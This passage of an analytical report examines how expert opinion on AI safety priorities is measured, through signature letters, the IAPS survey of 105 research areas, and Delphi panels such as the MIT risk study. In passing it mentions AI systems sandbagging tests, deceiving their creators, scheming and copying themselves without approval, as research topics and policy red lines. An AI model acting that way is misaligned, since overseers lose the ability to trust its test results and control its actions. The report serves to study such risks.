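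The institute then collected signatures for the finished list and published interviews in which some signatories qualified their support. One principle is that, because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it as a scientist but said it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He worried far more about job losses and terrorists. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the same principle as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that. A list of names would not show this difference, though the two would presumably fund different research.

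### Statements from a closed group

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) work on a smaller scale. Senior scientists from China and the West meet for a few days and issue a joint statement. Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Ya-Qin Zhang and Stuart Russell started the series in October 2023, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists five meetings up to London in 2026. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), lists 19 authors for the first statement. Five of them (Bengio, Russell, Zhang, Dawn Song and Max Tegmark) later sat on the eight-member committee behind the first *Singapore Consensus*, so agreement between the two documents is partly due to the same people working on both.

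The requests are mostly about policy. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines, things that no AI system should be able or allowed to do, such as copying itself without human approval or deceiving its creators. At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, they turned to misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend), according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. Tsinghua's announcement of the London declaration refers to the potential loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems.

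The most specific request for research came from the Venice meeting of September 2024. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the signatories urged states to prepare for emergencies, set up a "safety assurance framework" and support independent research on ways to verify developers' safety claims. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explains that the framework would require developers to show their own country's authorities that a system will not cross the red lines. The case for verification research is fairly easy to follow, because a rule that nobody can check is hard to enforce between rivals. But the case depends on the policy, so an expert who doubts that governments will ever agree on red lines has less reason to put verification first.

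Participants can sign a statement or decline. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a directory of the scientists, lists which statements each of them signed. Yao signed all of the first three statements, and Hinton signed two, those from Beijing and Venice. The directory has no label for partial agreement.

### The missing denominator

The Asilomar organisers could report a percentage because they asked everyone in the room. Most signature campaigns produce only a count. *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,386 signatures, which would be 69% of the employees who saw the text if 2,000 saw it, but only 7% if 20,000 did. Its organisers have not published how many people saw the text, and the list does not record those who read it and refused to sign.

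On the evening of launch day, Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, tried to estimate what share of each company's employees had signed. He divided the number of names from each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
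| Together | 4% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

These shares are useful mainly as a warning against reading "more than 1,000 employees" as "most employees". The Google row appears to compare DeepMind's headcount with signatories from DeepMind and elsewhere in Google, such as a security officer in its cloud business. All three headcounts also include sales staff, lawyers and others who may know little about the subject. Signatories had to work for one of these companies but did not need expertise in AI, so the list includes a recruiter at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta as well as the chief scientists.

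Concluding that 96% of employees disagreed would be just as wrong. Some presumably never saw the letter, and others may have agreed but not wanted to say so in public. The launch-day list, which the GitHub user akrolsmir saved as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, so nearly a quarter of the people who supported the text were unwilling to sign publicly by name.

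Signing is also harder for employees of some companies than others. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained on launch day that rival laboratories' talk was full of "doom", although his own chief scientist had signed. Anthropic's higher share may reflect greater worry among its staff, or they may just find it easier to sign a statement that their chief executive has signed.

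Signature counts also rise for as long as a list stays open. The 2015 letter went from about 70 names to more than 11,000 without a change in the text, and *Pacing the Frontier* gained about 250 after its first day. Such growth shows that more people heard of a statement and liked it, but the share of experts who agree may have stayed the same.

### What signatories add in their own words

Unlike the older statements, *Pacing the Frontier* lets its signatories post a comment in a personal capacity. These comments show how much people who signed the same text can disagree.

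- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet, but wants the option to slow down.
- David Clyde of OpenAI is afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than a rushed one.
- Luke Bennett of Anthropic sees "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down".
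- Francesca Surraco, also of Anthropic, wants binding regulation now, while Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes that any governance tools will not be "expansive or excessive".

A few commenters come close to naming a research priority. Zachary Kenton of Google wants better methods for overseeing AI systems as they become more capable, and calls the problem tractable. He leads a team that works on oversight, so he knows the subject well and has a stake in it.

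On launch day, 70 of the 1,134 signatories (about 6%) had left a comment. People with unusual or strong opinions are probably more likely to comment, so the comments are a poor guide to what the other 94% think. But they do show that hopes and fears about a slowdown vary widely among people who signed the same request. Readers of the 2015 letter had no such evidence, although its signatories' views were probably at least as varied.

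### Why organisers choose this form

Organisers of these statements seldom claim to measure opinion. The Center for AI Safety gave two reasons for its one-sentence statement: experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a public list of signatories would create "common knowledge" of how many shared that concern. In its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the Center also said it hoped to make the subject more acceptable in public debate.

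Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It matters most when nobody wants to act alone. A researcher at OpenAI may privately favour a slowdown and suspect that people at Google do too, but cannot make plans based on suspicion alone. Once their names are on a public list, each can assume the others have seen it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave common knowledge as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. An anonymous survey could find the same opinions but would not show which rivals held them. For this purpose, a broad text signed by many well-known people is better than a detailed one signed by few, and a ranking of research areas would be a hindrance.

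A statement can also bring in money. Four days after CSER's notice of the 2015 letter, Elon Musk, a signatory, announced $10 million for research grants to carry out the letter's recommendations, Stop Killer Robots reported. The Future of Life Institute was to administer the grants.

Critics often suspect the signatories of other motives. The Next Web's report on *Pacing the Frontier* includes the complaint that large companies use safety letters to keep out smaller competitors, and a remark by Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, that the company leaders who signed "could just stop". Neither complaint refutes the request, since a company can benefit from a rule that is also a good idea, and the others would not stop just because one did. But readers can't tell from a list of names what the signatories want, and a chief executive's signature is harder to interpret than a junior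 engineer's.

People who sign one statement can also sign the next, whereas money spent on one priority is no longer available for others. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, was rallying Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting open AI models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). OpenAI then endorsed the pacing statement too. The two requests do not strictly contradict each other, although a model that anyone can download is hard to slow down later. Huang had signed the 2015 letter, as had Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs another AI company and also signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

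## A survey that rated 105 research areas

O'Brien and colleagues gave experts a list of 105 research areas and asked them to score the ones they knew. They did the survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and published it in May 2025. It came closer than a signed statement to showing which research experts would fund first, because people who sign a statement never have to say.

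The survey collected ratings in a single round, unlike a Delphi study, so respondents could not learn from each other. For example, one respondent worried that research on forecasting new AI abilities, the top-ranked area, might help developers create dangerous ones. The other people who rated that area never saw the comment.

### Drawing up the list

The taxonomy has 20 categories, each with three to seven sub-areas. O'Brien and colleagues took most of the first draft from Anwar and colleagues and kept some of the wording. For example, the section "Managing Conflicts Between Different Values" became the survey item "Manage conflicts between different values". The IAPS team included only technical work on a model or its immediate surroundings, such as the hardware it runs on, and left out policy and social research.

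About 15 specialists then reviewed the draft in one-to-one conversations in late 2024 and suggested additions, cuts and clearer wording. O'Brien and colleagues decided which suggestions to accept, and acknowledge that their judgment may have biased the list. Three people who co-wrote the 2024 paper also gave feedback, so some of those who drew up the original outline of the field helped revise it.

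Respondents later proposed 16 further research directions in the comment boxes. Nobody scored these, and some might have ranked high. Expert lists can miss even common problems. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes staff teams at two English hospitals who listed what could go wrong when patients received two antibiotics. They left out missed doses, the most common failure in the hospitals' own incident reports.

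### Who answered

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers. Most had written papers that the team picked as examples of each sub-area, and the team found the rest through further reading and specialists' recommendations. The first 470 invitations went out on 21 December 2024. In February the team wrote to 45 more people in categories that had attracted few answers. By 4 March 2025, 53 people had rated at least one area.

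That is a response rate of 10.3% (O'Brien and colleagues print 10.6%). The figure is uncertain because the IAPS survey was anonymous and some invitees may have forwarded the link to people who were not among the 515. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), the survey that served as a methodological model, received answers from 51 of 92 invited experts, or 55%.

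Of the 43 respondents who described their backgrounds, about half worked in universities and most of the others in companies or non-profits. Only one worked mainly for a government. The main field was computer science or machine learning for 84% and public policy for 7%. This group is well placed to judge whether a technical project could succeed, but perhaps less able to judge how much harm it would prevent outside the laboratory.

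### What the two scores mean

Respondents chose one or more categories that matched their expertise. For each sub-area in those categories, they read a short description and rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They could also answer "I don't know" or skip the item.

- Importance was agreement that solving the area's core challenges, and putting the solutions into practice, would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
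- Tractability was agreement that about $10 million of additional, targeted funding over the next two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on those challenges.

Respondents made 546 assessments in all, about ten each.

The importance scale does not distinguish large harms from enormous ones. Research that would prevent an accident killing 150 people and research that would prevent human extinction both meet the threshold, and both can get a 5. The scale also measures how firmly respondents agree rather than how much harm they expect the research to prevent, so they may rate a modest benefit they are certain of above a huge one they are unsure about.

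Both definitions probably favor research on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. A test for knowledge of biological weapons reduces harm only if someone acts on the result, and the importance statement allows raters to assume that someone will. The word "measurable" in the tractability statement also suits a field that mainly produces measurements.

Slow or expensive research is at a disadvantage. Suppose $10 million would pay for a useful set of tests within 18 months, while a secure chip would need $200 million and six years but prevent far more harm. An expert who considers the chip much better value should still give it a low tractability score, because $10 million over two years would achieve little. O'Brien and colleagues chose that budget and period because they wanted to compare near-term grants, not "grand-challenge" bets, and because funders and officials often face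 decisions of about that size. The two-year period is also nearly over, ending in March 2027 for the last respondents.

### The ranking

The promise score is an area's mean importance multiplied by its mean tractability, with a maximum of 25. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either scale and ranked the other 76. These are the ten highest-ranked areas, with the number of raters in brackets.

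| Rank | Research area | Promise score | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence of new abilities and scaling patterns for particular tasks | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| 2 | Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| 3 | Evaluations of deception, scheming, persuasion and situational awareness | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
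| 4 | Monitoring and oversight of agents | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| 5 | Evaluations of hacking and other cyber abilities | 19.13 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 6 | Detecting latent capabilities that earlier tests missed | 18.59 | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) |
| 7 | Metrics and evaluations for groups of agents | 18.35 | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) |
| 8 | Multi-agent security | 18.29 | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) |
| 9 | Estimating the cyber threat from advanced AI | 18.06 | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
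| 10 | Managing conflicts between values | 18.00 | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) |

The first area is about predicting which new abilities will appear as developers build larger models. The sixth includes research on "sandbagging", where a model performs worse in a test than it could. O'Brien and colleagues count six of the ten as concerning evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The three lowest-ranked areas were theoretical work on how neural networks learn, and the lowest promise score was 4.67.

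The team also emphasise that all six areas on interactions among AI agents reached the top 30, and all six were in fact in the top 18. But each had at most seven raters, and because respondents chose whole categories, these were probably much the same people each time. The high scores are therefore closer to one small group's opinion than to six separate findings. The same applies to the evaluation areas ranked second, third and fifth, which belong to one category and had at most four raters each.

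The excluded areas include every item on fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models, such as robots. Among the excluded areas are watermarks for AI-generated text, methods for preventing a few companies from gaining too much power, and tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Too few people rated these topics, so their absence does not mean that experts consider them unimportant. O'Brien and colleagues spread their invitations fairly evenly across the categories, but the responses were uneven.

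O'Brien and colleagues also did not follow their stated rule for listing the 15 most promising areas, which was to keep only areas with a mean of at least 4 on both scales. Two of the 15, safety in multi-agent interactions (3.86) and understanding how language models reason (3.50), score below 4 on tractability. Two areas that do meet the rule, ranked 16th and 19th, are missing from the list. The most likely explanation is that the team printed the first 15 rows of the full ranking without applying the cut-off. The scores are unaffected, but a funder who relies on the rule would be misled about two areas.

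### What one more rating can change

The top area ranks first because the three people who rated its importance all gave it a 5. At least one other person rated its tractability but not its importance. If that person had given it a 2 for importance, the mean importance would have been (5 + 5 + 5 + 2) ÷ 4 = 4.25, and the promise score 4.25 × 4.25 = 18.06. The area would have dropped from first place to a tie for eighth.

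The same rating would have had much less effect on an area with many raters. Detecting latent capabilities had 16 raters, and an additional importance rating of 2 would lower its mean importance from 4.38 to 4.24 and its promise score from 18.59 to 18.00, a loss of about 0.6 points instead of 3.2.

Small groups are also more likely to produce extreme averages. If every rater had an even chance of giving a 5, three raters would all do so one time in eight, but 16 raters would all do so about one time in 65,000. The three highest and three lowest areas in the ranking each had only three or four raters on each scale, so chance probably explains part of their position. The high scores for monitoring agents (nine raters) and detecting latent capabilities are more trustworthy, as is the score for evaluation methodology, which ranked 14th with 14 ratings for importance and 15 for tractability.

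### What multiplying the averages does

Multiplying the two scores favours areas that do fairly well on both scales over areas that do very well on one. Designing AI to accommodate several value systems at once scored 4.00 on both, which gives a promise score of 16.00. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep data secret while a computer processes it, scored 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability. These have the same sum, but their product is only 15.67. O'Brien and colleagues intended this, because they thought an area should do well on both scales to be a priority.

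A more technical objection is that answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree" have an order but no fixed distance between them. Shebl and colleagues raise this objection to a method in which hospital staff score possible failures for severity, probability and how easy they are to notice, then multiply the three scores. Because a 4 on such a scale is more than a 2 but not necessarily twice as much, Shebl and colleagues consider the product mathematically flawed.

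We can test how much this matters by numbering the answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, which doesn't change what respondents thought. The top eleven areas keep their order. Below them, understanding how models reason falls from 12th to 14th, and controlling access to models falls from 44th to 48th. The small number of raters is therefore a more serious problem for the top of the ranking than the arithmetic is.

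Areas with the same promise score, which is the product of importance and tractability, can also suit different funders. Explainability (working out why a model gave a particular answer) and supply chain integrity (checking that nobody has tampered with hardware or software before it arrives) both scored 13.71. Explainability scored higher on tractability and supply chain integrity on importance, so a small foundation might reasonably prefer the first and a government the second.

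Averaging before multiplying also hides disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert gives an area 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another gives it 1 and 5. Both means are 3, so the promise score is 9, although each expert's own scores multiply to only 5. The promise score would also be 9 if both experts had given the area 3 on both scales.

### Important areas that $10 million would not move far

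Some areas scored at least 4 for importance but much lower for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues list the nine with the largest gaps.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) |
| Understanding how language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) |
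| Preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Protecting a model's parameters and encryption keys | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 (4) | 3.00 (4) |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) |

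Six of the nine are security problems. Eliciting latent knowledge means finding information that a model has learned but does not output. Iterated distillation and amplification trains a stronger AI system with the help of weaker ones, which break a hard task into parts that people can check. Access control tied for third on importance in the whole survey but ranked only 44th on promise. The area on how models reason is both on this list and among the 15 most promising because the team did not apply the cut-off.

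O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated security programmes costing more than $10 million over two to five years, and see a role for governments in funding them. This is plausible, but they did not ask the raters about larger sums. A rater may have given a low tractability score because the work needs $100 million, because only the companies that own the models can do it, or because nobody knows how to begin. More outside money would help in the first case, but perhaps not in the other two.

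### Experts who rate their own subjects

Respondents chose which categories to rate, so few of them had to guess about unfamiliar work. This also kept the questionnaire short, at about ten minutes per category. But many respondents were rating research like their own, and the introduction told them that the results would help guide funders. Someone who had published on a technique might be judging whether $10 million for that technique would be well spent.

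Such people may be too hopeful even when they are sincere. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, analysed a German and an Austrian study in which experts judged future technologies. The more knowledge people claimed to have of a topic, the more optimistic they were about it, partly because they underestimated how hard it is to get an invention into use. The effect was stronger among top experts in business than among those in universities or public administration. Tichy still thinks asking people to rate their own expertise is a sound way to select them, but advises mixing specialists with people who know less about the topic.

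The IAPS results are some evidence against a general bias of this kind. The three people who rated two areas of deep learning theory gave both a mean importance of 2.00, and ten raters gave research on the incentives of AI systems a mean of 2.90 on both scales. But O'Brien and colleagues could not check for favouritism, because the survey was anonymous and they did not use respondents' specialisms in the analysis. They suggest that later surveys take specialisms into account.

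O'Brien and colleagues also point out that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both scales, and call this a strong signal for funders. The signal is weaker than it looks. If a respondent rates ten areas, and each has an independent one-in-three chance of meeting that threshold, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (2/3)^10, or 98%. This matches the survey's figure, so the result is compatible with respondents who had doubts about most of the areas they rated.

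### Where raters agreed and where they split

O'Brien and colleagues measured disagreement by variance, the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean, and averaged the variances for importance and tractability. Raters agreed most about detecting latent capabilities, where the average variance was 0.29. Individual ratings worked out from the published figures show that all 16 raters agreed or strongly agreed that $10 million would bring progress, and 15 that the area was important. This is arguably the best-supported result in the survey, although all 16 had chosen the science of evaluation as a category they knew well.

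Multi-agent security, checking whether interpretability methods work, evaluation methodology and agent monitoring came next. These areas also have high mean scores, which partly explains why their ratings vary little. When a mean is close to 5, most ratings must be 4 or 5, which leaves much less room for variation than a mean of 3 does.

Raters disagreed most about formally verifiable AI architectures, which are systems designed so that mathematicians can prove something about their behaviour. This area had a variance of 2.80 across 12 raters. The published figures imply that at least seven of them rated its importance 5 and at least three rated it 1 or 2, although the mean of 3.92 suggests mild approval.

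Respondents also disagreed about the detailed study of a model's internal parts ("feature and circuit analysis"), where scores had a variance of 2.56, and about the security of data centres, where the variance was 2.21. Much the same seven or eight people seem to have rated the whole interpretability category. They agreed that testing interpretability methods is worthwhile but disagreed about one of the main lines of work that would produce such methods. O'Brien and colleagues did not collect the reasons behind individual scores in a way that would explain the split, and they recommend follow-up workshops to explore them.

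### What a funder can do with the results

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They had hoped for more answers. They describe the survey as one piece of evidence among many and its results as "directional", meaning that readers should trust the broad pattern more than the exact scores. They add that the concentration of machine learning academics may have favoured topics popular in that field.

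The broad pattern is more reliable than the order of the top ten areas. The two categories with the most raters were the science of evaluation, with 14 to 16 raters per area, and theoretical foundations and provable safety, with 10 to 12. The five areas in the first category had promise scores between 15.45 and 18.59, while the six in the second scored between 8.04 and 13.06, a gap that a few more ratings would not close.

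But different people rated the two categories, and theorists may just score more harshly than evaluation researchers. The survey can't correct for this because it had no item that everyone rated. Comparisons within a category are safer, since mostly the same people did the rating. In hardware security, for instance, seven people gave confidential computing a promise score of 15.67 and chips for computing on encrypted data 10.71. That difference is of some use to a funder choosing what to support within hardware security, but the scores are weaker evidence for one choosing between hardware security and evaluations.

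The advice to funders also goes further than the ratings. In IAPS's online summary, O'Brien and colleagues recommend spending on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, oversight tools and multi-agent research, which they call "currently undercapitalized relative to risk". More money may well be needed, but the ratings alone do not establish this, because respondents did not estimate how much anyone was already spending. Of the 31 who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote that a lack of money for talented staff was the main obstacle. The full report mentions $25 million in existing grants for testing agents on realistic tasks.

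O'Brien and colleagues hoped to keep a version of the survey continuously up to date, since research priorities can change faster than anyone can run and publish a questionnaire. No later edition appears to exist. The paper's online record lists only the version of 27 May 2025. A listing for the ICML 2025 conference has "Safety" instead of "Reliability" in the title but describes the same 53 experts and 105 areas. *AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), is the closest later ranking, and had experts score security projects for importance and cost-effectiveness. Saeri and colleagues had their panel rate risks, and proposed a separate study of how tractable the remedies are.

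## Delphi studies

Unlike the IAPS survey, a Delphi study gives respondents a chance to reconsider their answers after seeing the group's.

### How the method works

RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s with US Air Force money to forecast how new technology would affect warfare, according to Think Insights' *Delphi Technique*. *Tool 19*, a short guide to the method, mainly credits Dalkey and Helmer, who published an experiment with it in 1963.

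Because the panel is anonymous, a junior researcher can contradict a famous professor, and the professor can change her mind without embarrassment. The organisers also control the feedback, passing on the spread of answers and the arguments but leaving out what they consider irrelevant. This prevents speeches and quarrels, but whoever writes the summary can influence the next round. At the end, the organisers combine everybody's last answer into a statistic, usually weighting each expert equally, so the answers of those who still disagree with the majority also count. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, part of a forecasting textbook, recommends two or three rounds because experts tend to drop out of longer studies.

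The rounds are meant to spread knowledge, but they can also spread mistakes. Suppose five experts estimate how many of 100 attacks will get past an AI model's safeguards, and the true number is 10. They answer 10, 30, 30, 30 and 40, a mean of 28. The expert who said 10 has run the test. If her explanation convinces the others, the next answers might be 10, 15, 15, 15 and 20, a mean of 15. If she gives in because no one else agrees with her, they might be 30, 30, 30, 30 and 40, a mean of 32. The range shrinks from 30 to 10 in both cases, so an organiser who looked only at the spread would see the same progress towards agreement.

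Researchers can tell these cases apart when they ask questions with known answers. Rowe and Wright reviewed such experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi panels were more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and about equal in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one, and equally well in two. This is decent evidence that the rounds do more than make people conform. However, many participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, and experts who have published on a subject may be slower to change their minds.

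### Numerical definitions of consensus

Organisers need a rule for deciding when a panel agrees. For numerical forecasts, OTexts requires only that the spread of answers fall to a satisfactory level. For rating scales, organisers usually count how many answers lie close together. Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% to be exactly on it. (Their supplement gives the second figure as 50%.) In *Governing rapid technological change*, a study of European AI policy, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) called consensus high if more than 80% of the panel gave one of two neighbouring answers, medium if more than 70% did, and low if more than 60% did.

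These rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same answers. Ojanen and colleagues asked their panel how likely AI was to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. On a five-point scale, 18% answered 3, 45% answered 4 ("likely") and 36% answered 5 ("very likely"). This is high consensus under their own rule, because 81% chose 4 or 5, but not consensus under the MIT study's rule, because fewer than half chose the median answer.

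A measure of consensus that combines neighbouring answers can also include the neutral one. The European panel reached "high consensus" on whether safety concerns would soon lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models, with 41% calling this unlikely and another 41% neutral. A reader who saw only the label might assume that 82% thought the restrictions unlikely.

Besides ACCORD, researchers have written checklists such as CREDES (2017) and DELPHISTAR (2024) to make such choices visible. Broadly, organisers who follow them explain how they chose the panel, define consensus, report how many people answered each round, and describe the feedback. The MIT team reported most of this, so readers can examine their study closely.

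### The MIT panel

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, and approached others through professional networks. Participants also nominated colleagues (snowball sampling), and people could nominate themselves through a public form.

The team could calculate a response rate only for the first two channels, where 163 of 826 invited people (20%) completed the survey. About 109 other members, or 40% of the panel, seem to have come through the form or the networks. Nobody knows how many more people saw the form and ignored it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

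Panelists needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. All but three of the 272 panelists had the two years of experience. Of the 211 who gave their region, 79% were in North America or Europe, three were in Latin America, and two were in Africa. Universities employed 102 of the 227 who named a type of employer. Only nine worked for companies that build the most advanced models, so the panel had little inside knowledge of unreleased systems.

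The taxonomy came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which grouped 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories. Panel members rated only the categories in which they said they had expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Even the smallest group was twice as large as any in the IAPS survey. But the average member claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 categories, which suggests that many judged their own expertise generously.

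Most panel members are also among the paper's 188 authors. Only five authors belong to the core research team, and most of the others seem to have been on the panel. Their answers remained anonymous even though their participation was disclosed. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Two bank employees are among the authors, but the team says the bank did not influence the data collection, analysis or reporting.

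### Spreading 100 points over five levels

Saeri and colleagues gave each expert 100 points to spread over five levels of harm, according to how likely the expert thought each level was by late 2030. An expert who expected moderate harm but feared a small chance of disaster could record both, which a single severity rating would not allow. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, two of which are shown here.

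| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

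The other eight kinds of harm included damage to infrastructure, loss of privacy, and harm to democracy. For democracy, the catastrophic level meant its global collapse or lasting authoritarian rule.

Experts did this for each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team deliberately did not list these efforts, so one expert may have imagined safety tests and another an international treaty.

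MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* has an example of how the points become a score. An expert gives 20 points to negligible harm, 30 to minor, 30 to substantial, 15 to severe and 5 to catastrophic. The severity score is the average level, weighted by the points:

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

Another expert who gave 40, 15, 15, 10 and 20 points would also have a score of 2.55, but would consider catastrophe four times as likely. Readers therefore need to see the points given to catastrophe as well as the score.

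Like the promise score in the IAPS survey, the severity score treats all steps between levels as equal. Moving one point from negligible to minor raises the score as much as moving one from severe to catastrophic, though the extra damage is much greater in the second case. If we value the first expert's points at the lowest financial loss in each level, the 5 points on catastrophe represent an expected loss of $5 billion, and the other 95 represent about $15 million. A funder who wants to prevent as much damage as possible should probably pay more attention to the catastrophic points than to the severity score.

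### The five most severe risks

These five risks had the highest severity scores under business as usual. The square brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Experts in the field | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% [16.9, 26.4] | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% [12.0, 21.6] | 7% |
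| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% [15.1, 27.5] | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% [12.1, 24.8] | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% [8.9, 18.1] | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" refers to AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whatever causes the eventual harm. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack others. The two overlap, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, because an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in either. "Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems.

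The severity scores differ by at most 0.05 points, so the order within the top five means very little. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but their intervals overlap. The team calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random new panel from the existing answers and seeing how much the result changes. The intervals therefore show how much the results depend on which experts took part, but not whether the panel as a whole is too worried or too relaxed.

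Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a mean chance of catastrophe of at least 10%. With pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. The team chose 10% as a convenient reference point. A slightly different panel could have put false information, one of the 18, below 10%, since its interval starts at 8.9%.

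MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release, warns against combining these chances into one figure. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18). If all 18 referred to the same possible disaster, the chance would be 10%. The organisers did not ask the panel how far the risks overlap, so the study cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

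Readers can also mistake an average probability for a share of experts. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), apparently a report on this study, says in its headline that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. Experts in that area actually gave a catastrophe from such capabilities an average chance of about one in five, and almost all of them might think it possible. MIT FutureTech's *Delphi findings*, on the project's own website, could lead readers to the same mistake. It describes the bars on a chart as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", although experts spread their points over all five levels.

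A separate question asked all 272 experts to pick up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer agree on basic facts (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three risks at random, an average of 12.5% would have chosen each one, so the panel did have preferences, though nearly three-quarters of its members left out even the most popular choice.

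The two questions sometimes gave very different results. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked eighth among the top concerns but 20th by severity. The whole panel answered the question on concerns, but only those who claimed expertise rated severity, so it is hard to tell whether the difference came from what was asked or who answered.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The study's definition of "catastrophic" covers large economic losses that build up gradually, as well as single terrible events. In written comments, several experts reasoned that $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, and that AI-assisted fraud or cyberattacks already cost more than that, so a catastrophe by 2030 would require no new disaster. Another expert pointed out that if a million programmers who earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, their lost wages would reach the threshold even if society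 were flourishing.

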